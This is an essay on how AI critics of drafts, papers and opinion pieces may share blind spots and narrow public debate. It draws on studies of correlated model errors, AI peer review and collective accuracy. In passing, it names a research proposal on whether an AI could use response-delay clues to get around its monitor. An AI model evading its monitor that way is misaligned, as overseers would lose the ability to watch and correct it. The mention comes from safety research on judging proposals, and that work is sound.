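|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people | 21.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| AI critic | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Three people and the AI critic | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

If all flaws are equally harmful and each misleads only the readers of one piece, the AI critic is clearly better than the three people. But readers also compare what different writers say. Suppose the tenth flaw is a mistaken belief that buses have spare seats, and someone reads three of the ten pieces whose drafts contained it. If people had checked the drafts, the chance that all three still contain the mistake would be 0.216³, or about 1%. With the AI critic it is 100%, and the reader may take the agreement of three writers as confirmation.

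The AI critic can also do worse if the tenth kind of flaw is unusually serious. If a flaw of that kind does *w* times as much harm as any other, the total harm from surviving flaws is 0.216 × (90 + 10*w*) with human readers and 10*w* with the AI critic. The AI critic's total is larger once *w* exceeds about 2.5.

The example assumes that the AI replaces the human readers. If writers use both, only about two flaws survive, fewer than with either alone. Many bloggers have nobody to read their drafts, and for them the AI critic cuts the flaws from 100 to 10. The example also assumes that everyone uses the same critic. If half the writers used one with a different blind spot, ten flaws would still survive, about five of each missed kind, but readers could find corrected versions of both mistakes. Finally, the example idealises the human readers, since three friends who share the writer's politics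 probably miss many of the same flaws.

An overall accuracy score can't reveal a blind spot. Google's Paper Assistant Tool found about nine in ten of the known errors in a set of papers, but a critic could get that score either by missing a tenth of errors at random or by missing every error of one kind. Running the critic again helps distinguish the two. If the first run misses ten flaws at random, a second run should miss only about one of them, but if the critic has a blind spot, the second run will miss all ten again. Developers could also plant different kinds of known flaws in sound drafts and report how many of each kind the critic finds.

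### Whether a second model helps

A second model helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. They used two leaderboards, one with 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models' answers to about 12,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

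On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from Google and a company called Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. Someone who consulted both for a second opinion on those questions would almost never have seen them disagree.

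More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' estimates imply that two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong if both had average accuracy, and to about 74% if each was one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer or a basic design mattered more than accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

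Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and people would probably converge on them too. The answer keys may also contain mistakes, in which case two models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong. This would make accurate models seem to share more errors than they do. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier. If the pattern has continued, today's critics make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common.

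The same study shows why one model is a poor check on another. When the researchers used a model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked as correct any wrong answer that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. The same could easily happen with a newsletter draft, since many newsletter writers use AI for research. If a model gives a writer a false claim about fare evasion and the writer asks a related model to check the draft, the second model may well approve the claim. A critic that checks claims against outside sources should be less likely to make this mistake.

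Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With random rankings, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so some of the agreement between models may have been correct. But an op-ed writer who gets the same verdict from several models should give it less weight than the same number of independent opinions.

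Multiple-choice tests measure whether models choose the same wrong answer, whereas a critic with a blind spot fails to raise an objection. These two kinds of error are probably related, especially since different models also tend to produce the same arguments when they write essays. Nobody has given several AI critics the same flawed opinion pieces and checked which flaws they all miss.

### What AI reviewers weigh differently

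Peer review offers the best record of what AI critics focus on, because some conferences publish their reviews, so researchers can compare human and AI reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* makes this comparison for ICLR 2026, where an earlier analysis had found that AI generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. The AI reviews put less weight on a paper's clarity, relevance and impact than human reviews did, and more on its reproducibility, scalability and practical uses. They also scored papers a full point higher on average.

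Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference in scores may come from differences between the reviewers. Those who handed a review to a model may already have been less inclined to look for faults. Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2024 and found a much smaller gap, about 0.14 points. Their analysis covered reviews written with any AI assistance, though, and a model that writes the whole review may give higher scores.

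Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, avoided self-selection by having GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers that people had already reviewed. To calibrate its scores, they gave it a sample paper for each possible rating, one that all its human reviewers had given that rating. They also told it to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths. The model still overrated papers that people had scored low, though its ratings of the best papers were closer to theirs. Its reviews focused more than the human ones on empirical rigour and technical implementation, and less on the novelty of a study's design and the clarity of its presentation.

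If a critic is too generous to weak work, the writers who most need its help may publish poor drafts. Slight generosity does little harm when the draft is already strong. The model's ratings also varied a good deal with its instructions, so two people who instruct the same critic differently could get quite different verdicts on similar drafts.

Not every study finds the same differences. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, classified each sentence by topic in 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews from 2016 to 2025. Reviews written with AI help contained more summary and more about surface clarity, but less about originality and about whether others could replicate the work. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found the opposite on clarity and replication for ICLR 2026. The models had changed by then, and counting the sentences on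 a topic doesn't measure how much the topic matters to a reviewer's judgement.

All three studies did find, in some form, that AI reviews pay less attention than human reviews do to whether a paper is new or important. For a newspaper column, the equivalent question is whether the main argument is worth making. An AI critic might help the bus fare writer correct every figure in her piece but never suggest that the town's real problem is that the last bus leaves at six. A human editor might have told her to write about that instead.

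The largest deployment of AI reviewers so far shows how widely a single critic's tendencies can spread. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference in which one system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that had reached full review. The conference clearly labelled each AI review. In a large survey, authors and committee members found the AI reviews useful and rated them above human reviews for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. The system also detected a range of scientific weaknesses much better than a model given a simple request for a review.

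These results are good evidence that the system helped, but a survey can't reveal a blind spot that the respondents share or can't notice. An author who has overlooked a flaw will not mark down a review for missing it. If the system regularly missed some kind of weakness, it did so across the whole conference. AAAI reduced this danger by keeping its human reviewers, whereas the AI replaces them in the example of the 100 drafts.

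Human reviewers are often inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same papers, and one would have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. This is unfair to authors, whose careers can depend on which committee they get, but it also means that one committee's mistaken preference won't determine the outcome for every paper. An AI critic that applies one standard to everyone is more consistent, which is an advantage only if the standard is good.

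### Judging ideas without an answer key

Models are much better at finding mistakes than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, at least in AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on model-written proposals for experiments, such as one to study whether an AI system could use clues like response delays to get around its monitor. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

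The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. Models had to predict which proposal the researcher preferred. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and all of them were within the range that guessing could produce. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would be right 77% of the time. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting and scored 48% at the lowest, so writers who choose a lower setting to save time may get less accurate judgments.

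Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Baig and colleagues had generated each proposal in response to a question, and the models gave too much credit to proposals that answered their question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. When they hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though only 18 pairs allowed this comparison. Similarly, a critic given an editor's request for 500 words on bus fares might reward a piece for sticking to that brief and miss that it contains nothing new. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probability a model gave to its preference by as much as 25 points.

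A preference that differs from the experts' isn't necessarily an error. The ten researchers came from two organisations, and before the discussions they agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time. The 77% figure applies to pairs that the researchers found unusually clear. About a fifth of their disagreements arose because they valued importance, practicality and novelty differently, and more evidence might not have settled those disagreements. A writer who asks one expert whether an idea is worth pursuing may therefore get an answer that another expert would reject.

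The conditions also differed between people and models. One reader who replied to the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong calculated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time could have helped both the researchers and the model. Another reply suggested letting several models debate, since the researchers had been able to talk to one another.

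Models do much better in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Paper Assistant Tool showed that models are also good at finding errors in other people's work. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, so developers can train models on millions of problems and reward correct solutions. They can't train models in the same way to judge the value of a research idea when even experts disagree about it.

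Models are weak at judging proposals, but they do better at some other parts of research judgement. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. They designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the models used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the researchers had already chosen the problems. The models also learned from each experiment whether their last idea had worked, while a columnist deciding whether her argument is worth making gets no such results.

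AI critics are most likely to have blind spots where their mistakes are hard to prove. If a critic marks a correct equation as false, an expert can prove the error, and the developer may fix it. But when a critic regularly undervalues unusual arguments, each writer sees only a lukewarm comment on her own draft. Neither she nor the next writer who gets the same comment can tell whether the argument is weak or the critic underrates arguments of that kind.

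### Writing for the critic

Writers who use a critic often enough learn what it rewards. If its feedback always includes a question about how the town would replace lost fares, they start putting a paragraph on funding in their first drafts. A writer who revises until the objections stop, or has the critic score three versions and publishes the highest-scoring one, selects for whatever the critic rewards, even without intending to please it.

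Part of what the critic rewards is quality, and the rest is appeal, meaning features it likes that don't make the argument better. Suppose its score is the sum of the two, and that they vary independently, along bell curves, across the versions a writer might produce. If she picks a version that scores *s* points above her average, the expected gain in quality is

s × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

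If quality and appeal vary equally, half of the improvement in the score is real. But once the writer has fixed the obvious faults, her remaining versions may differ mainly in style. If quality then varies a quarter as much as appeal, a fifth of any further improvement is real. Early rounds of critique therefore improve quality more than later ones, though the score may rise as much in both.

Everyone who uses the same AI critic is adapting to the same preferences. Writers also try to satisfy human editors, but editors differ, so writers who please them don't all change in the same direction. An AI critic will also read 20 versions of a column, which few editors would do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, review 230 papers and institutional records on how writers adapt to AI evaluation in science. They argue that AI evaluation is easier to adapt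 to because it is more repeatable, and cite experiments in which authors could use repeated feedback to raise a paper's score without adding any scientific evidence. They also note that a higher score for the same content may mean only that the writing has become clearer, which benefits readers.

When writers adapt to a critic, its approval also becomes less informative. A developer might test a critic on ordinary drafts and find that the ones it approves are usually good. But once writers have learned its preferences, weak drafts can win approval too. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that tests on ordinary drafts can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are in practice. Writers would have more reason to adapt if they published their scores, as Gooen imagined bloggers doing with RoastMyPost.

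A writer who tries to satisfy a critic can turn an error it catches into one it misses. Suppose the critic questions every figure without a source but never objects to vague claims. The bus fare writer could replace her false figure with the statement that "collecting fares eats up much of the money". The critic would stop objecting, but the claim would still be false, and readers would no longer have a number to check.

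## What a community gains and loses when everyone uses AI critique

AI critique could improve every published piece and still leave the public worse informed. Readers learn from several pieces on a subject and from how writers answer one another, so the quality of a debate depends on more than the quality of each piece.

### Mill's case for unpopular opinions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the best-known reasons for keeping minority opinions in circulation. In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he argues that silencing an opinion harms the people who reject it even more than the people who hold it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is wrong, they lose the "livelier impression of truth" that comes from its collision with error. Mill also thought that rival opinions often each contain part of the truth, so a mostly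 mistaken opinion may supply something that the popular one lacks.

Mill was writing about censorship and social pressure, and an AI critic can't forbid anything. But if it rates a certain argument as weak for every writer and most of them cut it, readers are no more likely to see it than if someone had banned it.

His defence of false opinions doesn't cover every error. When the bus fare writer cut her false figure on collection costs, readers lost very little, because people learn from a wrong number only if somebody notices it and replies. The belief that free buses would fill up with rowdy teenagers may be just as false, but plenty of residents probably hold it, and supporters of free buses can't answer it in print if a critic has persuaded everyone to leave it out.

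A writer can ask a model to argue the other side, but Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe and defend them. Someone who relies on the evening bus and fears that the town would cut it to pay for free travel knows things about that bus that a model doesn't. Kim, Chang and colleagues found that five models together missed about a third of the main arguments that only one person had made.

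### Better estimates and a worse average

A simple identity from statistics shows how the members of a group can all get help while the group does worse. Suppose free buses would attract 100 more passengers a day, and four residents estimate the number at 80, 90, 110 and 130. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem and treats the variance as a measure of diversity.

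The residents are wrong by 20, 10, 10 and 30, so their average squared error is (400 + 100 + 100 + 900) ÷ 4, or 375. Their estimates average 102.5 and have a variance of 368.75, so the group's squared error is 375 − 368.75, or 6.25. The group does far better than its members because the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out.

Now suppose all four consult an AI critic whose estimate is 110, and each moves halfway toward it. In another version, the critic's estimate is 100, which is correct.

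| Critic's estimate | Residents' estimates | Individual error | Variance | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80, 90, 110, 130 | 375 | 368.75 | 6.25 |
| 110 | 95, 100, 110, 120 | 131.25 | 92.19 | 39.06 |
| 100 | 90, 95, 105, 115 | 93.75 | 92.19 | 1.56 |

The first critic cuts the individual error by about two thirds but makes the group error six times as large, while the second reduces both. Diversity falls by the same amount in both cases, so it can't explain why only one group got worse. The critic's bias determines the outcome, because everyone's estimate moves toward the critic's and the resulting errors no longer cancel.

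A critic can help individuals much more easily than it can help the group. If everyone moves halfway toward the critic's estimate, any estimate between about 64 and 131 reduces the average individual error, but only one between 92.5 and 102.5 reduces the group error. Most experiments on AI critique score each revised text separately, so they could detect a benefit for writers but not a loss to the group.

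The identity doesn't mean that more diversity is always better. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that the more diverse of two groups has the more accurate average only if their members are equally accurate individually. Adding wild guesses raises both the variance and the individual errors. The identity also doesn't imply that people should always defer to the average, an inference that the LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* disputes. After consulting the first critic, one resident estimates exactly 100, and adopting the group's average of 106.25 would make her estimate worse.

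Copying a good method can have a similar effect to sharing a critic. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulated people who each predicted an outcome from a few of the many factors behind it, then took a majority vote. When people could copy the methods of more successful predictors, the majority became less accurate. The most accurate groups had the least accurate individual members, who worked in isolation and earned more for being right when others were wrong.

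Averaging is a poor model of most argument, though. Readers don't average the opinion pieces they read, and they couldn't average the reasons in them. If one writer forgets that the buses are already full at rush hour, another writer's mistake about parking charges doesn't cancel the omission. A single good reason can also settle a question that a hundred people got wrong. And when residents disagree about whether free travel is worth higher parking charges, there may be no correct answer to measure their errors against. The identity is most useful for the parts of a debate that depend on a quantity, such as passenger numbers or costs.

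### Problem solvers who get stuck in different places

Arguments often improve in steps, as one person builds on what another has worked out. In 2004, Hong and Page presented a theorem about this kind of cooperation. Their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, shows that a team picked at random from a large, diverse pool of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to approach problems in the same way and get stuck in the same places.

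*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with a small example. Suppose there are four versions of a bus plan, from *a* (the worst) to *d* (the best), and three critics.

- Critic 1 can improve *a* to *b*, and *c* to *d*.
- Critic 2 can only improve *b* to *c*.
- Critic 3 can only improve *a* to *b*.

Critic 1 is the best single critic, but two copies of it do no better than one because both get stuck at *b*. Critics 1 and 2 together always reach *d*, even though critic 2 is weaker. This gives writers a reason to follow a strong AI critic with a reader who has different blind spots, even if that reader finds fewer flaws overall.

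The same example illustrates Romaniega's main objection. Critics 1 and 3 also differ from each other, but together they still get stuck at *b*. Critic 2 helps because it has an ability the others lack, rather than simply because it differs from them. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), had already called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". Other researchers have defended the theorem against that criticism. Romaniega accepts that diversity matters in decision-making but denies that the theorem proves it.

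Romaniega also points out that the theorem assumes nobody ever makes a solution worse and somebody in the pool can improve any solution that falls short of the best one. It also assumes the pool contains unlimited identical copies of each problem solver, so a team of the best can end up consisting of clones. When Romaniega replaced the clones and some other assumptions with ones he considers more realistic, ability beat diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes, more cautiously, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that we can't reliably determine when from these models.

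The assumption that everyone ranks the solutions in the same order fits public debate least well. Two residents may disagree about whether adding parking charges improves the bus plan or ruins it. They can't take turns improving the plan until they settle that disagreement, which is often what the debate is about.

### Settling on an answer too early

A community can also lose a good idea because everyone hears the same bad news about it. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), imagines four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she favours, so only the last two test the new one. Both get mildly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening.

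If all four researchers hear both results, even the most optimistic one's estimate falls to 0.46, and everyone returns to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment while working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have kept testing.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers arranged in a circle, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. Adding one researcher connected to everyone in the circle made the group faster but less reliable.

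A widely used AI critic resembles the researcher in the simulation. Suppose writers in two hundred towns propose a trial of free buses, and the critic tells each of them that the idea is unproven. If they all drop it, no town runs a trial and the idea stays unproven. The critic may do more harm than the researcher, who at least passes on new test results, because it repeats one judgement two hundred times. But writers can also find evidence for themselves, and they can still propose a trial even if they doubt it would succeed.

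The simulated effect is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. In the original, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also small in large groups. Among 100 researchers, those who saw everyone's results found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Researchers in the circle always found it, but needed 1,977 rounds.

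Limiting communication therefore helps only when the better option is hard to identify. That may be true of many political questions, since few towns try free buses and their results are difficult to compare. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than hiding evidence from people. A community can set a standard for how much evidence it needs before it abandons an idea, or it can include some stubborn members who keep working on the idea. A writer who keeps an unusual proposal after a lukewarm comment, because she has looked into it and still thinks it is right, plays the same role as those stubborn members.

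Stubbornness also has a drawback. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) note that whatever keeps a variety of approaches alive can also delay agreement on one that works. Zollman (2025) now describes the relationship between network structure and belief as "quite complex".

### Knowledge collapse

In Zollman's example, the community loses an idea through one round of bad luck. Andrew Peterson's model of *knowledge collapse* describes a slower loss. Peterson defines it as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the steps. Language models mostly produce typical ideas, and people who rely on them mostly encounter those ideas. These people publish texts influenced by what they read. Developers train new models on those texts, and the range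 of ideas narrows again.

Each step is an assumption that could be false. The first has good support, since models' arguments overlap far more than people's. The second depends on how much effort people make to look elsewhere. In Peterson's model, they can choose between AI help, which takes less effort, and other sources, and will seek out unusual information if they think it is worth the extra effort. The last step has not happened so far by at least one measure. Wright, Masud and colleagues found that the diversity of models' claims rose over about three years of releases.

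The process doesn't require AI to write anything. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself. A detector would not flag the article, but its substance would be the model's. The paper also notes that journalists who all read the top search results create a similar problem, though AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce. AI critique should put less of the model's thinking into published texts, because the writer starts with her own main argument. But the paragraph on parking charges in the bus piece would count as the model's thinking, and if two hundred writers added one like it, a future model would be more likely to suggest it.

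People who never consult an AI may be affected too. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike* (2026), Grimmett describes an opinion paper whose lead author, Zhivar Sourati, expects these people to feel pressure to conform once those around them reason in a certain way. A letter on bus fares might then look incomplete without a paragraph on funding, even if its writer had never used AI.

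Critique has a safeguard that simply copying an answer lacks. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of people who could learn from an AI that tracked the average of what people knew. The simulations reproduced Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying doesn't leave the population better off, because those who copy depend on others to do the harder work of learning. The population did better when people who had copied something that failed could override the AI and learn for themselves. The bus fare writer learned for herself when she looked up the town's budget, but many writers never find out that a comment was wrong, so no failure prompts them to do the same.

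*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses another model that predicts collapse, this time because AI replaces the human effort that produces shared knowledge. The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI is available, which nobody measured for the model. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge itself, which the paper finds increasingly hard to maintain.

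### What happened in science

Scientists have used AI for much longer than opinion writers have, and their papers leave a detailed record. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, using a language model to identify the 310,957 that applied AI methods.

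Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers each year, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't. But AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. When papers were converted into embeddings, a sample of AI papers spanned a 4.63% smaller area than a sample of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, so more researchers seemed to be building on the same popular result without engaging with each other's work.

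Critics of AI fear this pattern in public debate, with individuals gaining while the group's range narrows. But Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Science as a whole narrows only if AI papers replace more varied work, because additional papers can't remove existing topics. The researchers also say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

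The likely mechanism may not apply to opinion writing either. Most of the AI methods in the study were older data-analysis tools, which scientists used most where data was plentiful. An AI critic might still have a similar influence if it asks for a source for every claim. Arguments about cost come with figures, but an argument that free buses would make the town friendlier usually doesn't, so writers may drop the second kind more often, though nobody has tested this.

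Language models may be broadening what scientists read, even if scientists' topics are converging. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million papers posted to three online repositories between 2018 and June 2024. After scientists began using language models, they cited books 11.9% more often, and the other work they cited was newer and slightly less famous. Readers who reached papers through Microsoft's Bing also opened more books and more recent papers after Bing added an AI chatbot, compared with readers who came from Google. An AI critic that searches for sources could similarly lead a columnist to evidence that she and her readers would not otherwise have found.

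### When good writing stops being a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing no longer indicates good research when a language model helped write the paper. They scored each paper's abstract for complexity, based on word and sentence length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without a language model, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of AI assistance. Reviewers' scores at the ICLR 2024 conference followed the same pattern.

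The finding is a correlation, and people who let a model write most of an abstract may also take less care with the research. It also concerns AI rewriting rather than critique, because the researchers' detector looks for AI wording. But the result shows how a sign of effort can become less reliable once it is easy to produce. AI critique leaves the prose to the writer, but it could have the same effect on other signs of care, such as a source for every figure and an answer to the obvious objection.

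Editors and reviewers then need other ways to decide what deserves attention. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and institution.

STOC has tried asking authors to show that they understand their own work. As STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its committee feared a flood that would leave no time for proper discussion. For 2027, it adopted these rules as an experiment:

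- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names, and anyone can read them.
- Authors must send in a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, and authors must disclose any substantive use.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear in the video and give the talk, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers judge mainly the paper and don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

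These rules don't discourage AI critique. STOC offered it to authors in 2026 and, according to its *Call for Papers* for 2027, is exploring private AI tools to help authors before they submit. The video tests whether the author can explain the ideas in her own words. That is harder to fake than a well-organised paper, although she could rehearse a script that a model wrote. An editor could run a simpler version of the test by phoning the bus fare writer and asking how she arrived at the parking charges.

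It is too early to know whether the rules work, since authors don't learn the results until February 2027. Even with the limit, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, though there might have been more without it. The committee shows reviewers the authors' names because it wants people to stand behind their work, but reviewers may give a famous name the extra weight that Kusumegi and colleagues warn about.

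### Who gets to take part

Along with these losses, the community gains wider access to criticism. A columnist at a national newspaper has editors and well-informed friends, while most people who might write to a local paper have nobody who can tell them where their argument is weak. AI critique gives them that feedback. In the large arXiv experiment, the increase in revision came mainly from less established authors.

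Help with writing has had a similar pattern, in that the largest gains seem to have gone to people for whom writing in English had been the greatest obstacle. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that after adopting language models, scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0% to 89.3% more papers, depending on the repository. For scholars with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was 23.7% to 46.2%. The researchers guessed people's backgrounds from their names, which is error-prone, and more papers don't necessarily mean more good ones.

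New participants can make a debate more diverse even while AI critique makes each person's contribution more typical. Studies of homogenization don't capture this effect because they leave out people who would not have written without AI. In the earlier example of four residents and a critic whose estimate was 110, the group changes if the critic also gives two bus drivers the confidence to join in. They would have guessed 70 and 80, but they move halfway toward the critic's estimate and say 90 and 95. The average of all six estimates is then 101.7 and the group error is 2.8, lower than the original 6.25, although the critic is as biased as before.

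The drivers help because their errors offset the others'. If they had started at 120 and 130, the group error would have risen to 100. So the value of newcomers depends on whether they know something the existing writers don't. People who had no access to skilled readers often have such knowledge, because their jobs and problems tend to differ from those of published writers. But an AI critic might help the hospital's night cleaners join the debate and then advise them to cut the point about their fares as too anecdotal.

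Access to AI critique doesn't guarantee a writer readers. If it doubles the number of good letters but the local paper still prints ten a week, an editor has to choose among them. If she can no longer tell careful writers from careless ones by their letters, she may choose the names she recognises, and a night cleaner's letter will stay unpublished however much the AI critique improved it.
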